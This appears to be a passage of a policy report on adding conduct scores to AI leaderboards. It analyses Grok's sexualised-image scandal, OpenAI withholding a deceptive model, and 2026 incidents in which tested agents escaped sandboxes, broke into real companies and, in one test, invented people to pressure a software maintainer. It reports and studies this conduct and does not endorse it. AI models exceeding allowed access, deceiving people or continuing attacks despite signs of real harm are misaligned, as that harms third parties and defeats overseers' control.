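On 28 January 2026, two weeks after the second restriction, xAI released a new image model, Grok Imagine Image, according to LLM Stats' *Grok Imagine Image*. Arena ranks models on image editing, the ability that users had just abused. LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2026) had no xAI model in its top nine on 16 January. By 25 February, Arena had two in the top seven. The table lists xAI's ranks alongside its conduct.

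| Date | Capability ranking | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 first on the Artificial Analysis index | Antisemitic posts, then Grok 4's "Hitler" answers |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 first on Arena for text, then second | Higher sycophancy and deception scores |
| January 2026 | No xAI model in Arena's top nine for image editing | Millions of sexualised images; two restrictions |
| February 2026 | xAI sixth and seventh for image editing | |
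| May–June 2026 | xAI third for image editing | Sexualised deepfakes still online |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 scores 54 on the Artificial Analysis index | |
| November 2026 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 seventh for image editing | |

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, took third place in May in a near-tie with four other models, and Arena had only 6,068 votes for its entry. Grok 4.5 scored 54, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released within two days of it, scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that the company's video generator, Grok Imagine 1.0, topped an Artificial Analysis ranking.

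These tables show no sign that either incident lowered xAI's rank. The incidents could have done so only by changing how people voted on anonymous answers. The editing ranking may even penalise models that refuse abusive requests. Arena ranks editing models on how well they follow users' instructions, so a model that refuses will presumably lose to one that complies, unless Arena screens out such requests first.

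### Regulators, app stores and buyers

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by the time Conger and colleagues published their estimates. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Other countries threatened to suspend X and Grok.

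Public outrage and official threats came at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to X's final restrictions. But the form of those restrictions suggests that legal pressure mattered. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated ones only where they were illegal. A company responding only to embarrassment would have had little reason to vary its restrictions by local law. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok had meanwhile continued operating in the United States "with limited government intervention".

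Regulators were much slower to take formal action than to threaten it. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the European Commission's investigation as a test of the law. A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week.

Apple and Google could have acted within hours, and their policies prohibit such apps. They had removed similar "nudifying" apps by other developers, but by late January they had removed neither Grok nor X, despite an open letter from 28 women's and other advocacy groups. The US Department of Defense was no stricter after the earlier incident. On 14 July 2025, six days after the antisemitic posts, it announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It had presumably agreed most of the terms beforehand,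 but it did not delay the announcement.

Musk himself had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023 over how it collected data for research that showed a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when CCDH published its count of Grok's images. An independent leaderboard that scored conduct would need similar data and would have to budget for legal costs.

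### Whether a conduct mark would have helped

A conduct mark would have added very little during the scandal itself. The press had reported Oh's count by 7 January, so anyone choosing an image model that week could have read about Grok in the news. Losing a few places on a leaderboard is a weak threat compared with a fine of up to a tenth of worldwide revenue. xAI may also have had a commercial reason to keep the feature. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said a surge in traffic had brought the company's highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

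A conduct score could have been more useful before the scandal. A tester could have used a few dozen photographs of consenting adults, asked each ranked image editor to undress the people in them, and published how often it complied. The test would not have required an incident or any data from X. The tester would have had to try both the bot on X and the underlying model, because the filters that failed might have been part of either.

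A mark would also have been useful after the news moved on. A buyer who consulted Arena's editing table in May would have seen xAI in third place and no mention of January's events. Monthly retests could have shown that buyer which requests still got through, and whether the app and website had the same limits as X. Regulators already do something like this for other content. X now has to send Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror posts, and Ofcom remained concerned in October even though X had become faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

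A conduct score would depend on which conduct the operator chose to test. xAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has fallen, yet in October 2026 Arena named Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring of the 27 models in its Alignment Index. Both results may be right. Arena's index is based on 90,000 agent sessions, and the same company can make an honest coding agent and an unsafe image generator. But a buyer who saw a high alignment score next to Grok's name could easily assume it covered the whole product.

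### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. No leaderboard required this decision, and it may have kept OpenAI out of first place. The older GPT-6 Astra was one point below the top of the Artificial Analysis index that October, so a slightly better successor would have led the table.

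In the summer before the decision, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to tighten security and monitoring after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It had also found that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just insisted it had no need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore had financial as well as ethical reasons to avoid another incident, although investors might equally have punished it for falling behind.

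Outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short, because OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests. The company had an incentive to make a delay sound principled, but it confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, which makes it less likely that the delay was a publicity exercise. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

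xAI and OpenAI each had test results that showed a problem with honesty. xAI released Grok 4.1 and advertised its first-place ranking, while OpenAI held its model back. The two companies competed on the same leaderboards, so the rankings alone cannot explain the difference. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the companies must have differed in their other rewards for good conduct, in what they gave up by behaving well, or in how bad they judged the results to be. The rankings may still have pushed both companies toward release, with only OpenAI resisting.

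The image scandal is weaker evidence against rankings. Musk was publicly aiming for first place on Arena's text leaderboard just before the scandal began, but nothing on record links that goal to the missing image safeguards. xAI was not among the leaders in image editing at the time, and increasing engagement on X is at least as plausible a motive.

Adding conduct scores to a table of models would not have rewarded OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra either, because the model never went on sale and so would have had no row in the table. Only a scorecard that grades companies could count that decision in OpenAI's favour.

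## Counting incidents after the break-ins of summer 2026

The Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI paused some of its training, was the first of several that became public in the summer of 2026. In each, AI models entered real organisations' computer systems while somebody was testing how well they could hack. By August somebody had turned the incidents into a ranking, which was already wrong about Google and would not have been a good measure of conduct even with that error corrected. Such incidents can look ideal for a conduct score because they are concrete and involve named companies.

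### How the break-ins came to light

Laboratories and outside evaluators test hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To measure the most the model can do, they usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in the public product. These tests are safe only as long as the model cannot reach real systems.

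On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was behind it.

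Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the intruder was a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models had escaped from a sealed environment during an internal test, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broken in to get them. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face made its announcement.

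OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and it described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several laboratories. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company's website.

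On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what its review had found. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, and Irregular says it had notified all the relevant laboratories by the end of the month. Anthropic's review therefore probably led to the discovery of its competitors' incidents as well.

On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but had not told them what else they were allowed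 to do with it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise could not be solved within its limits. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and the next day OpenAI (2026) published its cases from both AISI's and Irregular's tests. Within days, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real company that shared a fictional target's name, again in a test that Irregular had helped to run. Meta's model was still in development, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

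Google took longer to disclose its incidents. Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google knew by the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Sabin (2026) writes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

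| Became public | Whose models | What they entered | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–28 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's production systems; four accounts on other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations' systems | Anthropic |
| 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside accounts and services, during AISI's test | AISI and OpenAI |
| 4 August | OpenAI | One website | OpenAI |
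| Early August | Meta | One company's system | Meta |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Third parties' systems, in January | Anthropic |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies' systems | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

Outside researchers also used the public records of a web-security service to trace agents back to at least 6 March (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The agents had tried three times to hack providers of public data, and the researchers linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that the targets included the University of New Mexico and an Australian government site, and that some agents may still have been active in September. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government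 Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two failed attempts, on the US Department of Education and on Canada's national library and archive. The researchers found no case in those records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

In October, AI agents targeted Epoch AI, which operates a leaderboard. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data. If Epoch had been scoring conduct at the time, it would have had to score an incident in which it was the victim.

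### What Felony Bench counts

Felony Bench, a satirical website made by Felpix, counts AI agents' crimes by company and presents the totals as a benchmark. In August 2026 it listed 8 each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 1 for Meta, and 0 each for Google and Moonshot (the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models). A note under the chart lets readers decide whether a higher score is better.

Felpix's ranking is meant as a joke, but it has dated entries, links to its sources and a counting rule, which is more than many serious rankings offer. It counts "unique instances where AI agents affect third-party entities", so escaping from a test environment does not count by itself. Felpix therefore left out an incident with Moonshot's Kimi K3 that the firm Frontier Security had reported. Including it would have raised Moonshot's count above zero.

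Sorting the 17 entries by where they happened gives a different picture from sorting them by company:

| Setting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Irregular's tests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI's internal test | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary use | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 8 | 1 | 17 |

Tests by two evaluators account for 11 of the table's 17 entries. Only one entry, in which an assistant cancelled other people's gym classes, involves a model in ordinary use. The table therefore contains hardly any deployment conduct in the strict sense. It mostly records what models did with reduced safeguards in tests that laboratories had agreed to or arranged.

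Google's count of zero was already out of date in August, because Irregular had by then told the company about Gemini's three break-ins. With those and Anthropic's fourth incident from January, the totals would be at least 9 for Anthropic, 8 for OpenAI, 3 for Google and 1 for Meta. These totals are more accurate but still don't show which company's models behave worst.

### How many chances each model had

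Felony Bench does not record exposure, here the number of test runs, but AISI published some of the data needed to calculate a proper rate. Its 122 runs covered seven models on the same challenge. One of the runs with unsanctioned actions was by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were by Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
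| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without an incident is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* clean runs a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 44 runs that limit is about 7%, more than twice the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 44 runs covered five models, or about nine runs each. The approximation is poor for so few runs, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 28%, so any one of the five could be as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5.

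A model that completes a large test without incident can still cause many incidents once it is widely used. A thousand runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000. If customers start a million runs a day under similar conditions, that rate would produce 3,000 incidents daily.

The formula is valid only for independent runs, and AISI's were not independent because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, where later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, chance would give GPT-5.6 Sol such a large advantage over Mythos 5 less than 2% of the time. Because misbehaviour could spread from one run to the next, the evidence for a difference is weaker than it would be with independent runs.

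Choosing the denominator is also hard. In July Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. While assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, it found the fourth incident in transcripts that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents of similar severity. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 although the number of incidents had risen. Both figures are true, but a company that could choose its own denominator would naturally choose the second.

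Incident counts also depend on how long agents run. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which gives an agent far more opportunities to cause an incident than a short coding task does. An operator would at least have to compare runs of similar length, with similar tools and safeguards, much as hospital rankings adjust for how ill the patients were.

Small counts also vary by luck. If Google's and Meta's models had the same true incident rate and the same number of runs, four incidents occurring at random would split three to one, or more unevenly, 62.5% of the time. Google's three incidents and Meta's one are therefore no evidence that Gemini is worse.

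### How bad each incident was

Felony Bench counts the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems and the cancelled gym classes as one felony each. OpenAI called the Hugging Face case unprecedented. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) says even the disclosures that followed it were "not of the same gravity".

The four entries for accounts on other services are probably the most inflated. Felony Bench describes them as compromised accounts "at four companies". According to OpenAI, its models used two of the accounts to help with the attack on Hugging Face and only read data in the other two. The case at Modal, a cloud-computing company, involved a customer's account and a flaw in the customer's own code. Modal's infrastructure was unharmed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

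The number of incidents depends on what each operator counts as one incident. AISI declared a single incident covering 10 affected runs and 19 unsanctioned actions, which it says "were not separate incidents". Felony Bench counted them as 6 felonies. Anthropic treated four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as one incident, because they shared a target and a cause. Counting each run separately would have raised Anthropic's July total from 3 to 6.

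Weighting incidents by severity is the obvious remedy, but different defensible weights can produce different rankings. In an invented example, an attempt that did no harm gets 1 point, getting into an account or one organisation's system gets 3, and compromising a whole platform gets 10. OpenAI would have 27 points from its eight entries and Anthropic 16, if the gym classes count as 3. But someone might reasonably judge attempts by what they could have led to. Mythos 5 tried to corrupt public software and to deceive real people, which AISI had never seen an agent do before. If these two entries get 10 points each instead of 1, Anthropic's total rises to 34 and it ranks worse than OpenAI.

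The facts needed to set the weights can take months to emerge. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An operator who scored the incident in its first week would have rated it too leniently.

### Who was responsible

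An incident involves at least a model and whoever set up the task, and in ordinary use a customer as well. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes security executives who blamed the test environments. One of them, Aviv Nahum of Above Security, described "preventable security mistakes" rather than an "autonomous rebellion". On this view, Felony Bench penalizes the laboratories for Irregular's misconfiguration.

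How much Irregular and its customers are each to blame remains unclear. Irregular told *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access. But a source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the environments had internet access to make them realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the laboratories are partly to blame even for the setup.

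Anthropic at first largely agreed with those who blamed the environment. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models had been misinformed and seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew much of this explanation, having rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. This second account deserves more trust because it rests on experiments and reflects worse on Anthropic.

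The faulty environment made the incidents possible, but models differed in what they did there. Anthropic built a similar exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took similar actions in roughly 30%. Giving every model the same flawed environment separates the model's contribution from the evaluator's much better than counting incidents does. The method's weakness is that models can recognize the test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and nobody knows how far the results carry over to real targets.

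Google's defence shows why a single run can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that the company had not disclosed the break-ins because "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini apparently stopped when it detected that it had entered the wrong systems, and took no information. Anthropic's internal research model had also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking. Gemini may be better behaved than Anthropic's model, or Google may have been lucky three times.

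Some of these incidents would also be hard to assign to an entry on a leaderboard. OpenAI says its prototype was never intended for release, Anthropic's research model was internal, and Meta's model was unfinished. A table of released models would list the Hugging Face attack only under GPT-5.6 Sol, although the stronger prototype may have carried out most of it.

Outside tests, it is often impossible to tell whose model acted. Transluce, a research organisation, keeps a public log called *Incident Investigations*. One October entry, about agents that searched old newspapers, is marked "Model and operator unknown". Another names MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past website restrictions, but in benchmark runs that someone other than their developers may have set up. Felony Bench's gym entry leaves open whether the user wanted the assistant to cancel other people's classes, in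 which case the user would share the blame.

### Why honest companies can look worse

Anthropic tied with OpenAI at the top of the August tally partly because it had reviewed its own systems for incidents. Without that review, its score might have been 5. Google had three incidents of the same kind, but its score stayed at zero for about seven weeks because it didn't disclose them.

Some arithmetic shows how large this problem is. Let *P* be the penalty that a leaderboard imposes for an incident, *q* the chance that outsiders discover a hidden one, and *C* an extra penalty for concealment. A laboratory that discloses loses *P*. One that hides the incident loses *P* + *C* if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is *q*(*P* + *C*). Disclosure is the cheaper choice when

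*C* > *P* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Extra penalty needed, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 20 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |

If outsiders find one hidden incident in ten, offsetting the incentive to hide incidents takes an extra penalty for concealment of nine times the original penalty. An operator that takes off 2 points for an incident would have to take off 20 for a concealed one. For serious incidents, the required penalty soon exceeds any sensible scale. An operator can reduce the problem by giving a smaller penalty for incidents that laboratories report themselves. Halving it lowers the extra penalty for concealment from nine times the original penalty to four times.

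Nobody knows the value of *q*, because estimating it would require counting the incidents that nobody has found. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, which suggests that victims alone would expose few incidents. Journalists, Hugging Face's security team, and Cable and colleagues' searches of public records have all made discovery more likely. Laboratories may also disclose incidents for legal or ethical reasons, even when a score gives them no reason to.

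A concealment penalty also does not apply to a company that never looked for incidents. Anthropic had to search its transcripts before it had anything to disclose, and a laboratory facing a large penalty might prefer not to search. To counter this, a leaderboard operator would have to give credit for the search itself, for example by publishing how many runs each company had reviewed and whether an outsider had checked the method. METR's investigation of the Claude incidents, for which Anthropic promised access to transcripts and staff, is the kind of check that could earn credit.

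### What incident databases collect

A leaderboard operator that did not want to rely on self-reported incidents could use existing databases, such as the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it qualifies as an incident. They group reports of the same event under one number and record who allegedly developed and deployed the system.

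The 55% rise in the database's count from 2024 to 2025 might mean that AI became more harmful, that more people used it, or that journalists paid closer attention. If use doubled that year, incidents per unit of use fell by 22%. The database has no measure of exposure that could settle the question, and it was never meant to rank companies.

The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on software. It gathers news stories, generates summaries and labels each event as an incident, where AI led to harm, or a hazard, where it could plausibly have done so. The labels can be hard to defend. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) concerns a flaw that people had exploited in demonstrations and Google had since patched. The software classified it as an incident, even though its written explanation was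 that the flaw "could directly lead to significant harms", which sounds like a hazard.

*Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (OECD, 2025) describes three flaws that Google fixed after security researchers reported them. The OECD's monitor counted this as harm that had already occurred. A score built on these labels would mark Google down for fixing reported flaws, which is roughly what a responsible company should do. Felony Bench had Google at zero for three real break-ins. The OECD does warn readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

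A narrower collection, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), is more careful about its limits. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which attackers used, or probably used, AI, and it graded the evidence for each. According to the site, its figures show what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened. Only 119 entries, or 41%, name the model involved. Only 57 come from two or more independent publishers, and since most known attacks came to light just once, many others probably never did. A popular or closely monitored model would also appear in such a list more often than an obscure one with the same safeguards.

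### What the law requires companies to report

Governments can compel companies to report incidents that journalists miss. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and an accompanying voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

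| Law | Who receives reports | Main trigger | Published by company name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain cases of deceiving the developer | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | Not required |
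| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | No public list |

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. None of the summer's break-ins is known to have hurt anyone, so most probably did not qualify. The last trigger in California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the escape from OpenAI's test environment fits, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would escape.

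The European definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice also mentions cyberattacks involving a model and gives companies five days to report a serious one. Hugging Face's case would probably qualify. But Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025, and companies that must report an incident don't have to tell the public.

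Confidentiality is the larger obstacle for a leaderboard. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state's first annual summary, due in January 2027, will not name companies. The summary could provide a rough total for the industry, but a leaderboard operator could not attribute any of the incidents to OpenAI or Google. The EU's rules also protect companies' confidential information. One argument for this secrecy is that companies may report sooner and more candidly if competitors can't use the reports against them.

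SB 53 may help a leaderboard more by protecting whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. If that raised the chance of discovering a hidden incident from one in ten to one in four, the extra penalty needed to make disclosure the better choice would fall from nine times the original penalty to three times.

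Governments could also publish more, as American regulators already do with crash reports for automated cars, which name the companies. Until they do so for AI models, leaderboard operators must rely on what laboratories admit and what outsiders happen to find. They could list those incidents beside a company's name, with links and the company's reply, without giving a number.

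## The AI Safety Index, which grades companies on conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially those from AI, already lists incidents by company, and its reviewers use them to grade the companies. In July 2026 it published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, a twice-yearly scorecard of nine companies. The institute says it aims to counterbalance competitive pressure by making safety practices comparable, so that neglecting them hurts a company's reputation. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the institute is trying to raise the reward for conduct, since it cannot lower the reward for capability.

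### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute starts with capability when it chooses companies. It consulted Arena's rankings of 11 April 2026, considered which companies were still investing in the most advanced models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in Arena's top ten by then, but the institute kept it for one more edition. It makes sense to watch the strongest developers most closely, but a company can escape the index by ranking low, whatever its conduct. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the nine companies in the July edition.

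Staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety test results, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for identifying and controlling severe risks |
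| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of much more capable systems |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

The July edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents and press reports, and some from a 35-question survey that the institute emailed to the companies in April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied to the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

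Seven outside experts, all volunteers, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. A written scale defines each letter grade. In Current Harms, for example, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly controlled, and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

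The rest is arithmetic. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the domains:

company score = (sum of the six domain averages) / 6

The published letter grades are consistent with rounding scores down. xAI's score of 0.65 is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F, but the company received an F.

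### The July 2026 grades

The table sets the July results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current Harms, December | Current Harms, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
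| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | not graded | F |

Some of these changes mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and one passage of the institute's text still gives it a C+. Two members of December's panel had left and a new one had joined, which could easily account for a shift of that size.

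xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is too large to dismiss in this way. Grok's millions of sexualised images seem the obvious explanation, but xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December, before the scandal. An F covers any average below 0.7. Across the six domains xAI lost about 3.1 points in total, so Current Harms can account for less than a quarter of the drop. Most of the rest came from Governance & Accountability, where xAI went from a D to an F, and from Information Sharing, where it went from a C to a D and had stopped answering the survey. The worst conduct scandal of the year had little room to affect the score of the company responsible, because its grade for harm was already at the bottom.

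### What the incident indicator lists

The July edition was the first with an indicator called "Major Safety Incidents & Response". The institute defines it as the record of publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products did serious harm or might have done, together with how the company responded. The reviewers received these entries:

| Company | What the entry describes | Main basis |
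|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers' use of Claude for espionage; Claude's possible role in a strike on an Iranian school | The company's own disclosure; press reports |
| OpenAI | Two shootings, a poisoning case and the deaths of two teenagers, all involving people who had used ChatGPT | Press reports, criminal investigations and lawsuits |
| Google DeepMind | Suicides and self-harm linked to Character.AI's chatbots; a suicide linked to Gemini | Lawsuits, five of them settled |
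| Meta | Romantic and sexual chatbots available to minors | Court filings; a jury verdict |
| xAI | Sexualised images of women and children | Researchers' counts; a class action |
| Z.ai | Collecting more data than users had authorised | A Chinese government agency |
| Alibaba Cloud | An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training | The company's own research paper |
| DeepSeek | A database left open on the internet; a cyberattack on the company | Security researchers; the company |
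| Mistral | Hackers' theft of its source code | The company's confirmation |

These events have little in common. Mistral and DeepSeek were at least partly victims. Mistral lost 450 repositories of code and data to a criminal group, and DeepSeek had to restrict registrations during an attack. Both companies may have had weak security, but neither case involves a model that harmed a user. Google's entry includes a suicide linked to its own chatbot, Gemini, but most of the cases in that entry concern Character.AI. One lawsuit alleged that Google was a co-creator of Character.AI and had contributed money, staff and technology. Google says that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models.

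Meta's entry includes a $375 million verdict in New Mexico, where a jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Meta had asked the court to keep its AI chatbots out of the trial, so it isn't clear that any of the penalty was for AI. A reviewer who treated it as an AI penalty might be marking Meta down for its social networks.

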